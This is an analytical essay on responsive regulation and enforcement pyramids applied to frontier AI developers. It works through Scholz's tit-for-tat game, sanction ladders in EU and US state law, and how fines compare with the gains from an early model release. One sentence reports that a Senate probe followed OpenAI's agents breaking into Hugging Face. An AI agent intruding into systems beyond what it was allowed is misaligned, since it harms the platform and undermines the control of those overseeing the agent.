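# Responsive regulation and enforcement pyramids for frontier AI developers

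## What responsive regulation is and where the enforcement pyramid came from

Responsive regulation is the theory that a public authority enforcing rules against companies should adjust its severity to each firm's conduct. The regulator starts with persuasion, moves to harsher measures if the firm fails to cooperate, and eases off once the firm complies. The theory's best-known device is the enforcement pyramid, which ranks sanctions from mild and frequent at the base to severe and rare at the top. Ian Ayres, an American lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, set out the standard version of the theory in 1992, though Braithwaite had been working towards it for a decade. Much of his evidence came from coal mines, drug companies and nursing homes. Whether the theory suits frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models,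 is a much newer question.

### Punish or persuade

Responsive regulation grew out of a dispute over why companies obey the law. One side held that a firm complies when breaking the law would cost it more than it gains, so regulators should prosecute readily and seek heavy penalties. The other side held that most firms accept the purposes of the law, so inspectors achieve more by explaining, advising and negotiating. The American sociologist Albert Reiss called these the deterrence and compliance models. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) describes a split in which most regulators believed in persuasion and most of the academics who studied them believed in deterrence. The academics took the regulators' mildness as a sign that industry had captured them, and the regulators thought the academics did not know how to get results.

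Braithwaite came to the question through coal mining. He grew up in Ipswich, a mining town in Queensland where a 1972 disaster entombed 17 men. For *To Punish or Persuade* (1985), he examined 39 mine disasters in Britain, the United States and Australia, and the five American companies with the best safety records. *War Games*, a review of the book (Elias, 1984), reports his finding that violations of the regulations caused the deaths in 25 of the 39 disasters. This is a good reason to have safety rules and make sure mines follow them, but it doesn't show how best to do that. Long-run trends don't show this either. Accidents killed 3,241 American miners in 1907 and 70 in 1983. Deaths also fell in Britain, although Britain had punished mine operators less since it nationalised the industry, while the United States had punished them more. Braithwaite looked for other causes, notably the strength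 of the miners' unions. He concluded that punishment and persuasion probably both work, and that persuasion works because the inspector could punish instead.

Regulators lacked a rule for which approach to use when. Braithwaite had proposed part of an answer in 1982, in *Enforced Self-Regulation*. Under his proposal, each company writes its own rules and the agency approves them. The company then polices itself, while the agency audits that policing and intervenes forcefully where it is weak. In the coal book, he made this arrangement one level of what he called a pyramid of escalation.

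### Six postulates

Braithwaite's 1990 paper *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* set out the reasoning in its simplest form and connected it to the work of John Scholz, an American scholar who had modelled regulation as a game. In Scholz's model, the firm wants low costs and the regulator wants compliance. He found that both often do best if the regulator plays tit for tat, cooperating first and then answering each of the firm's moves with the same move. Braithwaite had reached nearly the same advice from a very different view of what motivates business people. He argued that a policy is likely to be robust when a theory of calculating firms and a theory of partly conscientious ones both recommend it. That agreement is a fair reason to take the policy seriously, though two theories can also share a mistake. Both theories assume that the regulator can carry out its threats.

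Braithwaite's side of the argument rests on six postulates. In plain words:

1. Motives are mixed. Some companies obey only when it pays, and most obey most of the time because the law is the law. Every company, and every executive, has a side that wants profit and a side that wants to be law-abiding.
2. If a regulator only ever persuades, companies will exploit it whenever money is what moves them.
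3. If a regulator mostly punishes, it destroys the goodwill of companies that were trying to behave responsibly.
4. Punishment is expensive and persuasion is cheap. A punitive mines inspectorate spends more time in court than in mines.
5. Heavy punishment teaches an industry to resist. Companies hunt for loopholes, the state writes narrower rules to close them, and inspectors end up chasing small visible breaches while deeper faults go unattended.
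6. Where technology changes faster than anyone can rewrite the rules, the regulator has to rely mainly on persuasion.

Tit for tat suits these premises because the regulator does not need to know in advance which sort of company it faces. It treats each company as responsible until that company cheats, and does so again once the company reforms.

Braithwaite presented the postulates as premises, and the evidence for them is uneven. He had years of fieldwork to support the claim about mixed motives. Ayres and Braithwaite report that nursing homes often agreed to costly improvements even where the authorities never prosecuted anyone. Managers said they did so because the law required it or because the inspector was right about what the residents needed. Ayres and Braithwaite admit that this material cannot show how common each motive is. The only proportions they offer come from Chester Bowles,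 who estimated from his experience of American price control in the Second World War that 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule, 5 per cent would try to evade it, and the other 75 per cent would probably obey as long as the threat to the evaders was credible. This is one administrator's estimate, and it would be of little use for an industry with a handful of firms, where the regulator has to judge each one.

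The postulate about fast-changing technology applies to AI. This is a problem for regulators, because a company that stops cooperating has the most freedom where the rules are out of date.

### Two pyramids

Tit for tat gives the regulator two settings, cooperate and punish. Braithwaite put several steps between them, and in his example each step follows only when the one below it has failed. The regulator begins with persuasion, explaining what is wrong and encouraging the firm to fix it. Next it sends a warning letter. If the firm ignores the letter, the regulator imposes a civil monetary penalty, which requires no criminal conviction, and then prosecutes for a criminal penalty. If the firm still doesn't comply, the regulator temporarily shuts the plant or suspends the firm's licence. The last step is to revoke the licence, which ends the business. The area of each layer in the pyramid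 represents its share of enforcement activity, so the wide base implies that most cases end with persuasion.

Braithwaite cared about the pyramid's shape, not these particular levels. Ayres and Braithwaite thought that the example might suit workplace safety or nursing homes but would be wrong for banking. Scott's *The regulatory state and beyond* draws a pyramid for Ireland's Consumer Protection Act of 2007. The regulator has no licence to revoke, but it can move from advice through warnings, compliance notices, written undertakings, prohibition orders and fixed payments to prosecution.

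The sanctions in the middle of the pyramid matter as much as the one at the top. An agency whose only real power is to take a television station off the air will almost never find it politically possible or morally acceptable to do so, and the station knows it. Scott uses the term "broken pyramid" for this kind of arrangement, which has a wide gap between warnings and the next sanction.

Braithwaite's other pyramid applies to a whole industry, and its layers are styles of regulation. The base is self-regulation, in which the state and the industry agree on a goal and the industry chooses how to meet it. The second layer is enforced self-regulation, the arrangement Braithwaite proposed in 1982. The third is command regulation with discretionary punishment, in which the state writes the rules and officials decide whether to penalize a breach. The top is command regulation with non-discretionary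 punishment, in which officials must penalize every breach. Each step up gives the state more power to compel and makes regulation less flexible and more adversarial.

He wanted this second pyramid because companies often follow their trade association's advice when dealing with regulators, and an association that fears a stricter law has a reason to bring a reckless member into line. In an industry as small as frontier AI, the two pyramids may be hard to separate, since one company's misconduct could lead to new laws for the whole industry.

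Responsive regulation and the enforcement pyramid both rest on the claim that a firm will usually settle early if it can see where refusal leads. The severe powers at the top of the pyramid therefore keep most of the activity at the base. In 1990 Braithwaite went further and suggested that the more severe the top sanction is, the larger the share of cases the regulator will settle by persuasion. If a legislature removes the power to suspend or revoke licences, for example, the worst a stubborn firm can expect is a fine or a prosecution. Some firms will accept that risk, and the regulator will have to punish more often than before. On this view, a regulator that wants to rely mainly on persuasion should ask for severe powers.

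The claim depends on how powerful the firm believes the regulator to be. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss Keith Hawkins's study of British water pollution inspectors, who could threaten only very small fines but negotiated as if something terrible and unavoidable lay ahead. They infer that an agency's reputation for power may be only weakly related to its actual power. They add that a single determined company could expose the bluff in court.

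### The benign big guns

The association between harsh powers and gentle enforcement comes from a survey. For *Of Manners Gentle*, Grabosky and Braithwaite (1986) approached 101 Australian business regulators and fully interviewed senior officers at 96 of them, nearly all in 1984. A third of the agencies had prosecuted nobody in the previous three years. The researchers scored each agency on 39 features, mostly about enforcement policy and practice, and used a clustering program to group similar agencies, which produced seven groups.

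The "benign big guns" were a group of 17 Australian agencies that had severe powers but never, or hardly ever, used them. The Reserve Bank could take over a commercial bank or seize gold, the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal could revoke a broadcaster's licence, and the oil and gas inspectorates could halt production on a rig. These agencies hardly ever prosecuted either. A lawyer for the Australian Consumers' Association described the Tribunal's method as "regulation by raised eyebrows".

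The group also included the Patents Office and the Northern Territory's food inspectorate, which Grabosky and Braithwaite conceded made little theoretical sense there. One of the 39 features was whether an agency had enormous financial powers over companies and threatened to use them but never did, so the researchers had already put part of the pattern into the data that the program sorted.

A more serious limit is that the survey recorded what agencies did, not whether companies then obeyed. Braithwaite warned in 1990 that the data were not adequate to compare the effectiveness of the 96 agencies, and he offered the link between strong powers and gentle enforcement as a basis for speculation. An agency with vast powers may rarely use them because everyone respects it or because it is too timid to act, and the survey data cannot show which. Nor did any of the seven groups combine friendly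 encouragement of self-regulation with tough enforcement, as the pyramid requires. Grabosky and Braithwaite saw some movement that way, for instance in uranium mining, but in 1984 the responsive regulator was largely a proposal.

### The 1992 book and its influence

Braithwaite notes on his website that this work was called "responsive regulation" only after Ayres joined it. In their book, they used the pyramids as part of a larger argument that regulation need not be a choice between strong state control and deregulation. They also made other proposals, including tripartism, which gives public-interest groups a formal place alongside the regulator and the firm. Ayres and Braithwaite prescribed no single best method. They called responsiveness an attitude and said the right response would vary with context, regulatory culture and history.

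In 1984, eight years before the book, the scholar Susan Silbey had already blamed the failures of American regulation on agencies' responsiveness to their public constituencies, according to *Responsive regulation (2)*, a Regulatory Frontlines blog post on the history of the idea. The post attributes the 1992 book's success to good timing, practical examples, and the fact that both supporters and opponents of regulation could find their arguments in it.

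Governments adopted parts of responsive regulation. Scott gives the example of Britain, where the Enforcement Concordat of 1998 committed agencies to openness, proportionality and help with compliance, and the Regulatory Enforcement and Sanctions Act of 2008 wrote responsive principles into law. Some critics thought this weakened enforcement by prioritising soft measures where hard ones were due. Braithwaite later added a pyramid of supports, consisting of rewards and help for good conduct, alongside the pyramid of sanctions.

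### The developers and their regulators

Lobel (2025), in *The AI Regulatory Pyramid*, applies the pyramid to AI, arranging governance tools from soft and collaborative to hard and adversarial and arguing that the mix should vary with the context. The few companies at the frontier include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. As of late 2026, no single authority oversees them. In the European Union, the European Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office under the AI Act and can fine their providers. The United States has no federal licence for AI models, but the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most industries, and California's attorney general can seek civil penalties under a state law that defines frontier developers by the computing power they use in training. Britain's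 AI Security Institute tests models but cannot punish anyone. China's Cyberspace Administration requires companies to register many generative AI services before offering them to the public, which makes it the nearest of these bodies to a licensing authority.

Three features of these companies give reason to doubt that the theory fits them. The first is their size. A fine that would ruin a small mine operator may be an ordinary expense for Google, and closing a service that many people and businesses depend on may be as unthinkable as taking the television station off the air.

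A company's political influence and mobility can both make it harder to regulate. Grabosky and Braithwaite found some evidence that agencies were less ready to prosecute large companies than small ones, and Braithwaite acknowledged that Scholz's game implicitly assumes players of equal power. The agencies with the strongest enforcement powers in 1984 regulated businesses that could hardly leave, since an oil rig has to stand where the oil is and a broadcaster needs local airwaves. An AI developer that dislikes one government's rules can train its next model under another's, although this protects it less if it still wants to sell in the country it left.

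## Checking whether tit for tat can work between a regulator and an AI developer

The doubts about size, influence and mobility all concern what a developer would lose if it stopped cooperating. Scholz's *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (1984) works out when a firm that cares only about its own costs will cooperate with a regulator that plays tit for tat. The model is simple enough to apply to an AI developer, at least with made-up numbers.

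### The enforcement game

Scholz built his main example from two California air pollution cases. In one district, a firm and the agency agreed to change the production process, which cut hydrocarbon emissions by more than the legally required scrubber would have, and at lower cost. In another, a firm fought a similar rule for years and then installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed. Scholz put rough figures on these two outcomes and added two hypothetical ones. The table gives the firm's yearly cost and the yearly cut in emissions, which is what the regulator wants.

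| | Regulator is cooperative | Regulator is punitive |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | R (reward): $2 million, 100 tons | S (sucker's payoff): $4 million, 125 tons |
| Firm evades | T (temptation): $1 million, 50 tons | P (punishment): $3 million, 75 tons |

The firm's payoff is T if it evades while the regulator trusts it, R if both cooperate, P if both fight, and S if it complies and the regulator punishes it anyway. In Scholz's example of S, the firm develops a cleaner process and the agency then insists on the scrubber as well.

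If the two sides meet only once, the firm saves $1 million by evading and the regulator gains 25 tons by being punitive, whatever the other does. Each follows its own interest and they end up at P, which is worse for both than R. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Repeated meetings can solve it only if the two sides don't know which meeting will be the last. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod 1984) explains that if they do know, neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has one in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

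Tit for tat owes its reputation to Axelrod's computer tournaments. He asked game theorists for programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and ran the 14 entries against one another and against a program that moved at random. Tit for tat was the simplest entry and won, then won again in a second tournament with 62 entries. These results show that it does well against many kinds of opponent, but whether it would restrain a particular firm depends on that firm's payoffs.

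### How much the future has to matter

The weight w is how much the firm values the next round relative to the present one. Scholz calculates it as the firm's discount factor for later money times the probability the firm assigns to another round. Without discounting, w equals that probability, and the firm expects 1/(1 − w) rounds in all.

Against a regulator that plays tit for tat, a firm that always complies earns R in every round. A firm that always evades earns T once and P from then on. There is also a firm that alternates. It evades and earns T, complies during the punishment and earns S, and evades again as soon as the regulator has forgiven it. Axelrod showed that if neither permanent evasion nor alternation beats steady compliance, nothing else does. That gives the condition for tit for tat to hold:

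w ≥ the larger of (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S)

With Axelrod's payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the fractions are 0.5 and 0.67. So w must be at least about 0.67, which means the firm must expect at least about three rounds. At that threshold, steady compliance and alternation are each worth 9 points over the whole game, and permanent evasion is worth 7.

Now suppose that skipping a safety requirement also lets a developer release its model before its rivals, and that this advantage raises T to 5.5. The fractions become 0.56 and 0.83, so the firm must expect about six rounds instead of three. These numbers are illustrative and not based on any real developer's accounts. In this example, a 10 per cent increase in the temptation doubles the number of rounds required. If T reached 6, w would have to be 1, so another round would always have to be certain.

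In both calculations, alternation determines the minimum w. The developer to worry about breaks a rule, takes the penalty, complies for a while and then breaks another rule. Harsher treatment of persistent evaders does not deter it, because it never evades for long. The regulator has to lower S, for example with audits and restrictions that continue after the breach has ended. If S falls from 0 to −1.5 in the racing example, the required w drops back from 0.83 to 0.56. But Scholz also considered a firm that has already evaded and must accept S for one round to get back to R. If S falls as far as −3, such a firm does better to return only if w is at least 0.67. A penalty that continues after a firm starts complying again can therefore be too small to deter alternation, or so large that the firm keeps evading.

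The regulator can also make cooperation cheaper. In another of Scholz's hypothetical cases, the required w falls from 0.67 to 0.23 if the regulator lets cooperative firms use methods that cost them 10 per cent less. It rises instead to 0.92 if the regulator gets better at monitoring cooperative firms but not at catching evasive ones, and this raises the cost of cooperating from $9,400 to $9,550. An AI regulator could easily make this mistake, because cooperative developers are the easiest to inspect.

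### Mistaken accusations

Tit for tat needs each side to see correctly what the other has done. Suppose a regulator wrongly concludes that an honest developer hid a test result. In the next round the regulator punishes, while the developer, which has met only cooperation so far, complies. In the round after that, the regulator relents because the developer complied, but the developer evades in response to the punishment. They keep alternating in this way, and with Axelrod's payoffs each side averages 2.5 points a round instead of the 3 they would get by both cooperating. A second mistake can leave the regulator punishing and the developer evading in every round, for 1 point each.

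Real firms may not retaliate so mechanically, but there is reason to think a wrongful penalty damages cooperation for more than one round. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) argues that the strategy's success depends on the regulator's ability to keep the law aligned with morality, which includes matching legal guilt to what people regard as real guilt. A developer that knows it did nothing wrong will see the penalty as an attack.

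The usual repair is to forgive some of the time, a variant that Player's *The Morality and Practicality of Tit for Tat* discusses as Generous Tit for Tat. A regulator playing it lets some apparent breaches pass, which breaks the chain of retaliation, but the payoffs limit how many it can let pass. With T = 5, a firm gains 2 points from a single evasion and loses 3 if punished in the next round. If the firm cares about the next round almost as much as this one, the chance of punishment must be at least two in three to deter evasion, so the regulator can overlook no more than a third of apparent breaches. If the racing advantage raises T to 5.5, it can overlook no more than a sixth.

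A regulator could instead wait for two breaches in a row before acting, but a firm that evades every other round would never be punished. Scholz describes the opposite approach, a "trigger strategy" that permanently denies cooperation to any firm that exceeds a set number of minor breaches. It discourages small-scale cheating but gives a blacklisted firm no reason to reform.

The enforcement pyramid starts with a mild response to a suspected breach, which does little harm to an innocent developer and gives it time to produce its records. However, a developer that did breach the rules also faces only a mild response the first time. That may be acceptable with slow-moving firms. It is harder to accept where one early launch could bring most of the gain.

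### Whether a developer expects another round

Scholz estimated w for an ordinary company from its cost of capital. If that cost is about 20 per cent a year and there is one round a year, w is about 0.8. This is above the 0.67 required without the racing advantage but below the 0.83 required with it. On these illustrative figures, the racing advantage alone would make a typical company cheat rather than cooperate.

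More frequent rounds would help. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, report the objection that in some industries the regulator and the firm meet too seldom for a pyramid to work. Scholz reports that the American workplace safety agency had one inspector for every 1,515 sites, while California's milk and dairy inspectorate, which had a more cooperative reputation, had one for every 63. Frontier AI is far better placed, because a modest agency could assign a whole team to each developer. If the team and the developer met every three months, the same 20 per cent a year would give a w of about 0.95 per round, well above 0.83. However, the gain from skipping a test before a major launch might come all at once, which would make T much larger in that round.

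Meetings count as rounds only if the regulator finds out what the firm has done since the last one. Scholz treats slow detection as a longer round, so if the regulator takes two years to discover a breach, w falls from 0.8 to 0.64. That is too low for tit for tat to work, even without a racing advantage. Baldwin and Black describe an extreme case in English sea fishing, where the quota system relied heavily on boats' own catch reports. Boats under-reported extensively, and nobody could work out how many breaches went undetected.

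If a developer trains and tests its models on its own computers and cuts a safety evaluation short, outsiders may learn of it only when something goes wrong or an employee speaks up, and by then the company may have replaced the model. Quarterly meetings at which officials read the developer's own reports would not shorten this delay. For AI, slow detection is a more serious objection to tit for tat than rare contact, though a regulator with access to the company's systems and staff could detect violations sooner.

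A developer may also think that the game is about to end. Some people in the industry expect AI systems to speed up AI research so much that the first company to build them could gain a permanent lead. A developer that believes it is one training run away from such a lead has little reason to care about next year's inspection. Scholz similarly argues that firms on the verge of bankruptcy care little about future rewards. Axelrod's argument about a known last round implies that if the regulator also knows which run the developer regards as the last, it has no reason to keep cooperating before then.

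How much this weakens tit for tat depends on how likely the developer thinks it is to move beyond the regulator's reach. If it puts the chance at 10 per cent in any round, w falls by a tenth, from 0.8 to 0.72, which is still above 0.67. w comes close to zero only if the developer is nearly certain it will escape. A lead over competitors would not make a developer independent of the state, since it would still need electricity, data centres and customers in places where governments can act. A company such as Google also deals with the same governments over its other businesses, so it has more future rounds at stake than OpenAI or Anthropic, whose business is mostly AI.

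Companies that are behind in the race may be tempted too. Scholz cites his work with Syng Rhee, which found that firms falling behind their peers on general performance were the most likely to break the law. In his model, this would fit a low w, if such firms doubt they have much of a future. The model leaves out firms that obey the law without calculating whether it benefits them, and the condition is stricter than necessary for those firms.

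A regulator with only half a dozen developers to oversee can study each one's position and remember its record. This helps because, as Scholz warns, a standard set for the average firm loses the cooperation of firms that care less about the future, and treating groups of firms differently can look like discrimination. But a small group of firms can also coordinate. Scholz notes that firms acting together can offer an agency a lower standard of compliance, and that the agency is better off accepting if its only alternative is to fight all of them. He thought this most likely when a single-industry agency oversees a well-organised industry.

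### Too many regulators

Scholz's game has one regulator facing one firm. Baldwin and Black point out that responsive regulation looks most convincing in this two-sided arrangement, where the regulator can send clear messages. In their 2005 research for Britain's environment and farming department, they found that three bodies shared enforcement of the cattle identification rules, and four shared enforcement of the rules on the group of brain diseases that includes BSE. Firms may then not know who is demanding what or whom to listen to, a result Baldwin and Black call regulatory "white noise".

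The leading AI developers were in this position in 2026. Besides the European, Californian and British authorities, they dealt with several parts of the US federal government. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, according to Axios in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (September 2026). On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The next day, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (September 2026). A developer trying to work out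 how the federal government was responding to its conduct would have seen the White House trusting the industry to police itself while the Commission investigated the industry.

Besides sending mixed signals, multiple authorities can punish a developer for cooperating. If a developer reports a safety failure to one authority, that authority may be patient while another sues over the same report, so the developer has complied and received S. Suppose this happens to one honest report in ten, and that firms which hide their failures escape because the second authority never hears of them. With Axelrod's payoffs, the average reward for cooperating falls from 3 to 2.7, and the required w rises from 0.67 to 0.85, slightly more than the racing advantage raised it. Scholz saw a similar danger with a single agency, which may crack down on every firm after a well-publicised disaster, including those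 that have cooperated.

Having several regulators helps in some ways. One may act where another is timid or has not noticed a breach, and a developer that outlasts one inquiry still faces the other regulators, so the game is less likely to end. Tit for tat would work better among overlapping authorities if they all agreed to give a developer the same credit for a failure it reported to any one of them. American agencies could agree to this among themselves, but they could not promise how a senator would respond.

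## Building the ladder of sanctions and setting the penalties

Even if all the authorities overseeing a developer agreed on how to treat it, their threats would work only if the developer believed them. An agency whose only serious power is drastic, like Braithwaite's television regulator, cannot make its threats believable. A developer that compares costs will multiply the cost of a sanction by the chance that the regulator will use it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a ban on a model would cost $1 billion, but the developer sees only a 1 per cent chance that the regulator would impose it. The expected cost is $10 million. If the developer sees a 30 per cent chance of a $100 million sanction, the expected cost is $30 million, so the smaller sanction is the stronger threat.

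Middle rungs also make the top rung easier to use. A regulator that has already warned, fined and delayed a developer can tell a court that it tried less drastic measures first.

### The ladders that exist in law

The European Union has the longest ladder. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that escalate in sequence. The Commission can demand documents and information. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model, with access that may extend to source code. It can then require the provider to correct a breach, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a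 risk only after it has evaluated the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern" about a Union-wide risk.

Fines can accompany any of these steps. *Article 101* of the EU AI Act sets a single ceiling of 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer counts as large if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same thresholds. Its maximum fines are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million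 for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Illinois set the same fines in the law that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The law also requires outside audits. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the audit requirement starts a year later.

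At the end of October 2026, two New York legislators introduced a bill with many more levels of sanctions. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that the bill would let a state office limit the computing power a developer uses and let the attorney general ask a court to halt dangerous activities. PYMNTS, a business news site, reports that it would replace single fines with daily ones.

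| Law | Rungs, mildest first | Largest fine | Missing rungs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (enforceable since August 2026) | Information request; evaluation of the model; required measures; market restriction, withdrawal or recall | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | A stated daily fine; a licence to suspend |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Published safety framework; incident reports within 15 days; civil penalty | $1 million per violation | Compulsory outside checks; daily fines; any power over a release |
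| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Registration; published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours; civil penalty | $1 million, then $3 million | State-licensed examiners; daily fines; limits on computing power |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Disclosure statement; incident reports within 72 hours; yearly outside audit from 2028; civil penalty | $1 million, then $3 million | Sanctions other than fines |
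| RAISE Act 2.0 (a bill) | Quarterly reports on automated AI research; yearly outside audit; civil penalty; limits on computing power; court orders | $1 million a day, then $3 million a day | A licence to suspend; power over releases outside New York |

The European ladder is flawed because one maximum fine covers every breach, so a provider that withholds a document faces the same maximum as one that ignores an order to withdraw a dangerous model. The Commission must consider the gravity and duration of the breach when it sets a fine, but it decides how to scale the fine. Article 101 also mentions a "periodic penalty payment", the usual European term for a fine that grows until the company complies, but does not specify how large it could be or when the Commission may impose it.

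Some of California's duties, such as reporting critical safety incidents, apply to every frontier developer, but the penalty clause covers only large developers, a category that depends on revenue. A company that has spent heavily on its first model but sold little could fail to report an incident and owe no penalty under that clause. RAISE Act 2.0 would avoid this by covering developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, whatever their revenue.

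The Illinois audit adds a way of finding breaches. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the developer must keep the audit report for the life of the model plus five years, so an investigator who learns of a problem late will still have a record to examine. The sanctions are less novel. The state can fine a developer by the day for missing a disclosure deadline, according to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, but the ordinary fine for an unsafe practice is a single sum.

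New York has not specified the sanction for developers that fail to register. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state may act against them, but that a spokesperson declined to explain how. This uncertainty might frighten a cautious firm, but a frontier developer has lawyers who will ask what the penalty is and advise accordingly.

Congress has not enacted a ladder of sanctions for frontier AI developers. A draft federal bill would allow penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Other proposals include ways to suspend dangerous systems, but none had become law as of November 2026, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie.

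A regulator needs a response beyond mandatory disclosure for a developer that publishes a false account of its safety tests, because the false account defeats the transparency rule. There is still a case for stopping at disclosure for now. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A responsive regulator would also start there, in line with Braithwaite's sixth postulate.

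### What the fines amount to

In *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026), Axios cited unnamed sources for the largest revenue figure yet reported for OpenAI. The figure is an unaudited run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a year. At $70 billion a year, a company takes in about $133,000 a minute, enough to cover California's maximum fine of $1 million in about 7.5 minutes and the $3 million maximum for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois in about 22 minutes. Under RAISE Act 2.0, a repeat violation that lasted 30 days could cost $90 million, or about 11 hours of revenue.

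The European ceiling of 3 per cent comes to $2.1 billion, or about 11 days of revenue, only if turnover for the whole preceding year was $70 billion. A fine in 2026 would be based on turnover in 2025, which was much lower. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion that year, according to Sherwood News in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). Three per cent of $20 billion is $600 million, or about three days of revenue at the 2026 rate. The actual ceiling would probably be lower still, because a fast-growing company earns less over a year than its latest run rate suggests.

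A fixed cap is the largest share of revenue for the smallest company it covers. For a developer that has just passed the $500 million threshold, $1 million is about 17 hours of revenue instead of 7.5 minutes. A percentage cap avoids this, but the European version counts the whole company's turnover, including business unrelated to AI. Christoph estimates that 3 per cent would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent. Google could be fined many times more than OpenAI for the same breach, whether or not it gained more from it.

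New York and California both lowered their maximum fines. New York's were originally $10 million and $30 million, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). California legislators cut SB 53's cap from $10 million while drafting it, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. These cuts matter less than they seem to, because a developer with a run rate of $70 billion takes in $30 million in less than four hours.

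The penalties in an earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have made more difference. The bill, which never became law, set fines of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and up to 30 per cent for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If that computing cost $1 billion, the maximum would be $100 million and then $300 million. Such a fine grows with the size of the project and can penalize a company that has no revenue yet. But the regulator has to establish what the training run cost, and the developer, which keeps the accounts, has an incentive to leave costs out.

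### The expected penalty for an early release

Suppose a developer with annualized revenue of $70 billion could release a new model a month early by skipping a safety test that its own framework requires, and that the model would raise its revenue by 5 per cent. A month's revenue is about $5.8 billion, so releasing early would bring in about $290 million more.

The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance that the regulator detects and proves the breach. If that chance is one in two, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $500,000, and the developer still expects to gain more than $289 million. To remove that gain, the fine would have to be at least $580 million. Under RAISE Act 2.0, a repeat violation would have to last more than 190 days to draw a fine that large.

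The table gives the lowest chance of detection at which each maximum fine outweighs the gain. The last column assumes that the new model raises revenue by only 1 per cent, which makes a month's lead worth about $58 million.

| Maximum fine | Gain of $290 million | Gain of $58 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California) | Certain detection is not enough | Certain detection is not enough |
| $3 million (New York or Illinois, repeat violation) | Certain detection is not enough | Certain detection is not enough |
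| $90 million (RAISE Act 2.0, repeat violation lasting 30 days) | Certain detection is not enough | 64% |
| $600 million (EU, turnover of $20 billion) | 48% | 10% |
| $2.1 billion (EU, turnover of $70 billion) | 14% | 3% |

The assumed gains could be too high or too low. Serving customers costs money, so profit from the extra month would be less than the extra revenue. But a developer that reaches customers first may keep some of them for years.

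The fines in the table are maximums, so they make the laws look stronger than they are. The Commission has to show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, hear its defence and keep the fine proportionate, and the Court of Justice can then reduce or cancel it. This takes time. Christoph points out that the Commission opened cases within months of starting to enforce its Digital Services Act against large online platforms, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. If a developer discounts the future by a fifth each year, as in Scholz's estimate for an ordinary company, a $600 million fine imposed after two years is equivalent to only $384 million today. The required chance of detection then rises from 48 per cent to about 75 per cent.

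California's cap applies to each violation, and the penalty clause does not specify whether skipping a test for a month is one violation or thirty. An attorney general who persuaded a court to count more violations could win a higher penalty, but would need about 290 violations to match the larger gain. A developer might also lose customers if a court found that it had broken its own safety promises, which would hurt it more than any fine in the American laws. This would matter most for a developer that sells to banks or governments.

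In this calculation, doubling the chance of detection deters as much as doubling the fine. It may deter more in practice, because a larger fine also gives a guilty developer more reason to hide the breach. If the chance of detection is one in ten, no European fine would be large enough to offset the $290 million gain, even for a developer with a turnover of $70 billion. Outside audits and protection for employees who report breaches raise the chance of detection, so they are part of setting the penalty, although they appear elsewhere in a statute.

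### Middle rungs that cost time

A regulator could also take back the time a developer gained by breaking a rule. If skipping a test saved a month, the regulator could delay the developer's next release by a month. The delay has to be longer when detection is uncertain. If the chance of detection is one in two, it takes a two-month delay to cancel a one-month gain, and if the chance is one in ten, it takes ten months. This assumes that the next model is worth about as much per month as the last one. The calculation is the same for a developer of any size, because a larger company gains more from an early release and loses more from a late one, so the regulator doesn't need to see the developer's accounts.

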